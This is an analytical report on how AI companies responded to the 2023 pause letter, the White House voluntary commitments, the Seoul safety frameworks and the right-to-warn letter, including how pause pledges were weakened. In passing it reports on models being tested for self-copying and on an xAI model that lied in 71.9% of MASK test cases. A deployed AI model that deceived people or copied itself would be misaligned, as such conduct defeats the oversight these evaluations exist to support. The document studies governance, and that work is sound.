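No government imposed a moratorium, but some officials took up the wider request for regulation. On 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act called on President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit on powerful AI, The Jerusalem Post reported. They wrote in their letter (European Parliament, 2023) that the draft Act dealt with specific high-risk uses, and that they now also wanted rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They cited the pause letter by name, rejecting its "more alarmist statements" but agreeing with its "core message" that rapid progress called for political action (China Daily, 2023).

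### The statement that lab leaders signed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did senior executives at Microsoft and Google. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

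The new statement was in one way more alarming than the pause letter, because it focused on extinction. It was also much easier for a lab to accept, because it named no action, deadline or responsible party. A company could sign it and start a training run the same day. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, argued that this was a large part of its appeal to people like Altman, since the statement made the technology sound powerful while leaving the companies' options open.

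Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, explained the statement's brevity differently. He told Meyer that longer statements can bury their main message and that "people might object to small details". The center's stated aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. A statement written for that purpose would leave out policy whether or not lab leaders were expected to sign.

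Both accounts can be true even if lab leaders were sincere. Someone can believe both that AI might cause human extinction and that a six-month pause would not help. Altman had by then called for regulation in testimony to the US Senate, as Fortune (2023) noted, so he publicly supported at least one remedy.

Mostaque ran an AI company and signed both the pause letter and the second statement. His company made image generators, so a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would probably have affected it very little. The DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter had less at stake than Hassabis, who would have had to carry out the pause. These cases fit the view that people's support for the pause depended on how much they stood to lose from it. Meta's absence from the second statement needs another explanation, since signing would have required almost nothing of the company.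 Its chief AI scientist dismissed fears of extinction, and the company may have disagreed with the statement. Leaders' beliefs seem to have mattered most when they had little to lose by signing.

### Eight promises to the White House

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading labs in May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The published text does not show who proposed or resisted each clause, so readers have to infer what happened between May and July mostly from the result.

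The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contain eight promises. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). These tests were to check whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on each major new model. The last two promises were to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

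The promises about particular models applied only to future ones. In the July version, these were models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, a threshold close to the one in the pause letter. The institute had wanted labs to stop training such models, while the White House asked labs to test, guard and report on them. The version that companies signed in September compared each new model with the company's own best. Under the July wording, those clauses would have required very little of a company well behind the leaders.

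Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, identified several omissions soon after the announcement. The companies promised to test models but did not say what test result would stop a release, or promise that senior managers would see the results before deciding whether to release a model. The companies also agreed to release model weights "only when intended", without saying when release would be appropriate. The watermarking commitment covered sound and images but apparently not text, which is harder to mark.

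The gap on releasing weights may reflect how the commitments were negotiated. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant and sometimes warned that open release would help criminals. A text that all seven could sign therefore had to avoid the question. If each company had a veto, the final document would probably contain mainly what the least willing signatory could accept on each point.

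Several requests from the pause letter, including outside testing and watermarks, have counterparts in the commitments. But the companies accepted none of the more burdensome ones, such as a limit on training, independent audits or new liability. There is no public evidence that White House staff worked from the letter, and watermarking was a fairly obvious idea by 2023. Still, this selection is what we would expect if companies accept the requests that burden them least, and the White House accord of 2026 followed the same pattern.

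Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum to share safety information, as they had just promised. Ee and O'Brien thought White House support might also ease fears that such cooperation would break antitrust law. They did not predict whether the commitments would lead to regulation or hinder it.

Governments then agreed to cooperate on AI risks at a British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and companies pledged in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

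### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept their promises to the White House. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only public evidence and judging each company by its flagship model as of 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and had to supply a source and a quotation for each point. They agreed 76% of the time, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

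One indicator measured whether a company gave access to its model weights only to staff who needed it for their work. The controls had to apply to the weights themselves, so general security measures did not count. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not, because it described tools for managing access in its policy without specifying that they restricted access to weights. Google got the point for stating more broadly that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes. Another careful reader could have scored Google or Anthropic the other way.

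Companies met an average of 52% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25 (83%) and Apple met four (13%). The averages for individual commitments varied widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
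| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. Another version of the paper puts the average for securing weights at 23% instead of 17%, and the overall average at 53%. That version gives Palantir full marks for security because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, which is enough to account for the higher security average. The security average is limited evidence by itself, since one scoring decision can change it this much.

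### Whether low scores mean broken promises

The average of 52% does not show that companies broke about half their promises. For the commitment on weights, the 17% measures what companies disclosed. A company that protected its weights well and said nothing about it would score zero, even though the commitment did not require anyone to publish their security measures. Some of the 11 companies at zero may have had poor security, but the scores don't show which ones. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met every security indicator, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

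Some of the promises could only be kept in public, so silence about them is much better evidence of a broken promise than the scores on security. A reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. The companies also promised that their reports on new models would include the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only five of the 16 got that point. Google and Amazon described their testing but left out the results. A few of the other companies may not have released a model that the promise covered.

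The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged about 45%. The two-month difference is too short to explain a gap that large, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the promises better. Apple signed in July 2024 and had only about five months, so its 13% is weak evidence of whether it would eventually have kept its word.

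Vague or undemanding wording raised many scores. Every company got a point for describing what its model could do, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. Every company also got a point for joining a forum on safety, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking largely because their flagship models did not produce sound or images. Without those four automatic points, Cohere's score would fall from 43% to 35%. The researchers also credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

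Some criteria were strict enough to lower scores. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit because the fund focused on what AI can do rather than its nature, limitations or effects.

Reviewers can judge the same promise differently depending on how they read it. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's reward programme for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. They cited an OpenAI document from 2023, so a later change to the programme probably does not explain the disagreement. Stein-Perlman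 also said the wording was so loose that a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies".

The two reviews agree more closely on red-teaming. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for the full range of listed risks. But a company can test for every listed risk and still do it badly. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

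Even a perfect score would not show that the White House changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what companies were doing before July 2023 or score companies that never signed. A lab that already tested its models and published reports would have scored well without changing its behaviour. Defenders of the commitments made a more modest claim to Transformer, that promises were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers try out ideas before writing them into law. That is plausible, and it makes the commitments more useful as a draft of future rules than as a restraint on the companies that signed.

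### What the pause letter achieved

The letter failed in its main request, since no leading lab agreed to the pause and no government imposed one. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, told a conference in France in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. A campaigner could argue that nobody expects to win an opening demand in full, but an unrealistic demand may also have made it easier for labs to dismiss the signatories' smaller requests.

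The letter also divided people who might have supported tighter rules. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that some researchers whose work the letter cited had disowned the campaign. Critics said the institute cared more about imagined catastrophes than present harms. The institute answered that it also took present harms seriously and had backed laws to address them.

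Supporters of the letter argue that it succeeded by drawing more attention to AI risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in April 2023 that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". There is some reason to doubt this, because in its FAQs on 31 March the institute had described a pause by the racing companies as its "central hope". Tegmark spoke less than three weeks later, when it was already fairly clear that the labs would not stop. But the letter had included regulation from the start, and the institute also wrote in the FAQs about channelling political will.

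Public attention grew. By late May a poll had found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Lab leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed a statement about extinction risk two months later. The letter probably helped make such warnings respectable by showing that well-known scientists would sign them. But ChatGPT had become popular only months earlier, and GPT-4 came out just before the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, then left Google and began warning about AI in public. Any of these could have moved public opinion without the letter.

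The best evidence of the pause letter's political influence is the letter from the 12 European legislators, because they cited it while asking for something specific that they had the power to write into law. But even they said they were reconsidering their work because the public had suddenly gained access to powerful AI, which had improved rapidly over the past year. The pause letter may have brought their request forward by a few weeks or given them political cover for it. There is no comparable document for the White House commitments, only the fact that they came four months after the pause letter.

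## Company safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish their own limits on severe risk and to stop work on any model they could not keep within those limits. This was a conditional version of the pause that signatories of the pause letter had wanted fourteen months earlier. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China.

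### What the companies promised

Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in the AGORA collection of AI policy documents, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It would explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe its safeguards. It would continue developing or releasing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the thresholds. If no safeguard could achieve that, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

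The pause letter would have stopped the largest training runs immediately, regardless of test results. Under the Seoul commitments, a company stops only when it concludes that its own model has crossed a threshold the company set. Governments and other "trusted actors" can advise on that threshold. Companies can also change their approach later if they publicly explain why, and can withhold some commercially sensitive details.

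The text was fairly strict in two respects. Thresholds had to be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model had breached them, and the promise not to develop or deploy a model made no exception for a company whose rivals continued to do so.

Three signatories had already promised most of what they agreed to in Seoul. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the summit. Before the earlier Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had recommended "being prepared to pause development or deployment". When the government asked companies for such policies, Anthropic responded with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Signing in Seoul required little new work from these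 three companies, while several others had to write a framework from scratch.

The British government chose a new set of promises when companies had not fully kept the previous set. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the government's safety institute test their models before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked about mandatory rules, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

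### Who met the deadline

Three days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, the British government added Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai to the list of signatories (MLex, 2025).

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published its assessment of the original sixteen companies on 19 February. It found that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

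The ten companies that failed included Meta, which had released a framework the week before the summit, and xAI, which had released a draft. The Midas Project graded the quality of each policy as well as its existence, and another reviewer could reasonably have graded some of them higher. Its complaint that the thresholds were vague is harder to dismiss, because the companies had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

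Z.ai, one of the signatories, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also advised Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. More than a year after the deadline, neither company had faced a formal penalty, because the commitments provided for none. Z.ai's home country may explain its lack of a framework more than indifference does, since the institute's reviewers described the company as deferring to Chinese government guidance.

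### xAI's draft and its missed date

Gallagher, a member of the Midas Project, writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the framework xAI released in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, without publicly explaining why, and the Midas Project drew attention to the lapse.

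xAI published a fuller version of its framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Public criticism in May may have helped prompt it, but xAI had also just agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which calls for a framework too. The August date fits the European timetable at least as well as it fits the criticism.

The new framework set an unusually precise limit, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Gallagher recounts that one week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking,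 scored 49%.

A limit that permits lying in almost half of the test cases is a weak safeguard, but anyone could see when xAI had exceeded it. A company with a vaguer threshold could have released the same model without giving critics a number to cite. Public shaming therefore punishes companies more reliably for breaking precise promises than vague ones, and companies that notice this have a reason to write vaguely.

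### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. When journalists asked about the missing card in early April, Google said the release was experimental, it had already tested the model for safety, and it would publish a card once the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April. In late April, it published a fuller version that mentioned outside testing.

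The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June with a mock trial of the company. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted firm timetables for publishing safety evaluations and details of which outsiders had tested each model. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, some by third parties. It also confirmed that Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

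Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on which part of the text one reads. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they carried out the commitments. They set no deadline for a model card, so Google could publish late without clearly breaching any one clause. Its description of the release as experimental is a weaker defence, because the signatories made no exception for experimental releases and members of the public were already using the model.

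The protest and the letter came months after Google published the card, so they cannot have caused its publication. Press questions came about two weeks before publication and might have prompted it, although Google said it had always intended to publish. The real test of the campaign was whether Google would behave differently next time, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that on 12 February 2026, Google released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.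 A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, Google had again released a new model to the public before publishing its safety results.

### How the pause clauses changed

Publishing a model card late does a lab little harm. A pause clause could take away months of its lead over rivals, and the wording of that clause itself changed.

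| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2023: only models at "high" risk or below, after safeguards, "can be developed further" | 2025: "halt further development" at the most dangerous level, but "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a risky system |
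| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or add other protective steps, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta | 2025: stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | 2026: a weakened or voided pledge, in the institute's judgement |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The framework described a pause as a "last resort" that might be necessary.

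OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, kept a commitment to halt development if a model reached the critical level, for example by becoming able to improve itself without human researchers. Development would resume only after the company had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, so it may change the commitment before it ever applies.

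The new clause about rivals concerns what OpenAI calls marginal risk. Suppose another company releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and does little to prevent misuse. Criminals can then use that model, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's own models prevent less harm. In that case, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

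These conditions are substantial, and the clause permits weaker safeguards without mentioning a pause. It affects pausing indirectly, because a model is less likely to fail a lower requirement. The main weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. If every careful lab adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the level that the others had to exceed. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on the line about adjusting requirements.

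The same document also removed persuasion from the risks that could stop a release under the framework. In 2023, OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and its first worked example was a newly trained model that it would hold back for being too persuasive. In 2025, it moved persuasion to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

**Anthropic.** The promise in the table comes from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. If a model grew more capable than the current level allowed, Anthropic had to reach the next level of safeguards or stop.

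Anthropic loosened parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy several times before 2026, and it logged the changes. In October 2024 it stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of security, it dropped the requirement that this level stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some are persuasive. For example, it said the three-month cycle had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

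Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. However, a footnote added in 2024 allowed the company to lower those safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold first.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

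- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

That leaves out the case in which Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with less careful developers, but that this situation looked likely enough to prepare for. So the promise lapses in the circumstances that the company expects. In April it clarified on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026) that it "remains free" to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is without a written policy.

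In February 2025, the week before the Seoul deadline, Google said that its safeguards could depend on whether rivals adopted them too. It argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant company adopts them. That may be true, but Google's Seoul commitments included no such condition. By early 2026, according to Semafor, the heads of Google's AI division and Anthropic had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

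Meta's 2025 framework included a promise to stop, but it limited some protections against theft to what was "commercially practicable". This allowed the company to weigh its profits when deciding how well to protect a dangerous model. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with making its framework more detailed, but still counted it among the companies that had retreated. The institute gave no reason specific to Meta in its key findings.

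The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four cases differ more than that verdict implies. In its main recommendations, the institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but gave no such instruction to OpenAI or Meta. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", but none of the published clauses goes that far. OpenAI's clause, for example, forbids any adjustment that the company judges would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

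### Did competition erode the promises?

Company officials have said that competition mattered. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported. The racing models predict this pattern, in which labs promise to slow down only if their rivals do.

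The other explanation is that the early promises were unworkable and the new ones are more candid. Anthropic (2026) made this case when it announced the change, using biology as its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A rule to stop at a threshold is difficult to follow when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it.

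Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a slowdown. Gallagher notes that Karnofsky does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a promise that depends on a company's own findings gives its staff a motive to find no dangerous capabilities. On this view, dropping the promise could make the company's risk assessments more honest.

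In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Critics, including Steven Adler, said the wording was clear.

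The framework's text gives OpenAI a little support. Its description of the danger mentions the ability to act independently, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release. This case is evidence that the early frameworks were badly drafted, and that a lab under pressure to release a model will tend to choose the reading that allows the release.

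Some bloggers gave Anthropic credit for changing its policy openly. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, criticised the retreat but argued that breaking a commitment officially now showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. Anthropic also said that it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided not to because that would have defeated the policy's purpose. A company interested only in appearances might well have chosen the looser definitions.

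The new wording helps separate the two explanations because each accounts for different parts of it. Poor measurement explains why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement to make a "strong argument" that risk is contained. It does not explain why the company promises to delay when it leads the field but not when a careless rival is close behind, since measuring a model's danger is equally hard in both cases. Google's phrase about whether others "adopt similar protocols" and OpenAI's clause on rival releases also have nothing to do with measurement.

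Anthropic's third argument was that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". But a pause clause is meant to make a company that cannot build the safeguards stop until it can. The difficulty counts against the clause only if one company's pause would do no good, and Anthropic's case for that depends on what its competitors would do.

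Competition therefore explains the loss of the unconditional promises better than poor drafting does, though poor drafting explains some of the other changes. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. If a careful lab stops and careless ones overtake it, the world may end up less safe, as the company argues. But the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, but it made the promises anyway, hoping that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would act by the time the promises became hard to keep.

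OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later made frameworks compulsory. Anthropic kept its promise for its third level of safeguards, which it introduced in May 2025 as a precaution, while still unsure whether its models needed them. It described the costs as reasonable, but it rewrote the policy before reaching higher levels, where the costs might have been unreasonable.

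The new laws have not restored the companies' earlier promises. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal compliance and said some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Companies can still weaken such extra practices without breaking the law.

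## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter on the right to warn

In the week of the Seoul summit, OpenAI also faced a demand from former staff about its exit terms, and it gave in within six days. Twelve days later, current and former employees asked OpenAI and its rivals for much broader protection for people who warn about AI risks. The labs have slowly granted some of that request, but not its boldest part. Both demands concerned what OpenAI's staff could say and came within three weeks of each other, so they make a closer comparison than the exit terms and the pause letter do.

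### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, paid its employees largely in equity, meaning a share in the company. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to own it, and technology workers generally think of vested equity as they do wages already paid. OpenAI's exit documents gave departing staff 60 days to sign away their legal claims against the company or lose their vested equity. The documents also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox report that Willison quoted.

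Vox later obtained hundreds of pages of documents showing how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases, the company gave former employees seven days to sign. When one asked for another week, a representative insisted on the deadline. Another former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity, but told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. Equity is worth very little if its owner can never sell it, so the second threat was nearly as serious as the first.

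Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

### What OpenAI conceded, and when

OpenAI conceded more as the week went on. It first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." In his apology on 18 May, Altman added that the company was already changing its paperwork. These concessions removed the threat to equity but left former employees bound by promises they had already made.

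On 22 May, Vox published documents with executives' signatures. The same day, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them. It sent former employees messages about this on 23 May. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also told them it would not enforce their non-solicitation clauses, which typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues.

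Bloomberg reported that the release did not cover "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. People with mutual terms had probably been senior enough to negotiate them, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics quiet. OpenAI did not promise everyone equal access to tender offers until June, according to CNBC.

Who knew about the clause is still in dispute. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month before the Vox report. But Kwon's signature was on a separation letter, and Altman's was on the 2023 incorporation papers. Fortune (2025) reported on a later court filing in which a former employee declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. The declaration was part of an effort by former employees to weigh in on Elon Musk's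 lawsuit against the company, so it is hardly neutral, but it suggests that the apology failed to restore some people's trust.

### The four principles

Kokotajlo helped organise the second demand. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

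Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee who signed by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

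1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

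As a concession, the fourth principle would require staff to use a company's anonymous reporting process first, once the company had set up an adequate one. Until then, they would remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, in a statement quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* It also agreed that debate was important and pointed to an existing anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. On the five-grade scale, OpenAI's response was an acknowledgement and Google's was silence.

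### What the labs have done since

The labs have acted most on the first principle. OpenAI had met much of it before the letter appeared, and its June change to tender offers removed another way of punishing critics. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

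Companies have made partial progress on the second principle. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, which forbids retaliation and confirms that staff can report to government agencies. In its October framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge. Neither company publicly offered a channel to an independent organisation with expertise in AI, which the signatories had asked for. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven developers including Google DeepMind, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

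The third principle requires a culture of open criticism, but outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has one. OpenAI has the best-documented record, and much of it is discouraging. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Almost nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, and other employees may draw their own conclusions. A channel for warnings also doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. In their *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, for example, Lau, Frame and colleagues report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff concerns about the oversight of model testing.

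None of the three companies has publicly accepted the fourth principle.

### Why the first demand succeeded so quickly

OpenAI gave up little by dropping the exit terms, and it kept its ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect its technical secrets. The fourth principle would have required much more. An employee who decided that internal processes had failed could have published confidential material. The company could not have known in advance what would come out, so even an employer that took safety seriously might have refused.

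The labs' answers to the letter itself also fit this explanation. They moved furthest on contract terms, where they had little to lose, and did not accept the principle that threatened their secrets. The same people made all four requests on the same day, so neither timing nor the signatories' standing can explain why the labs treated the requests differently.

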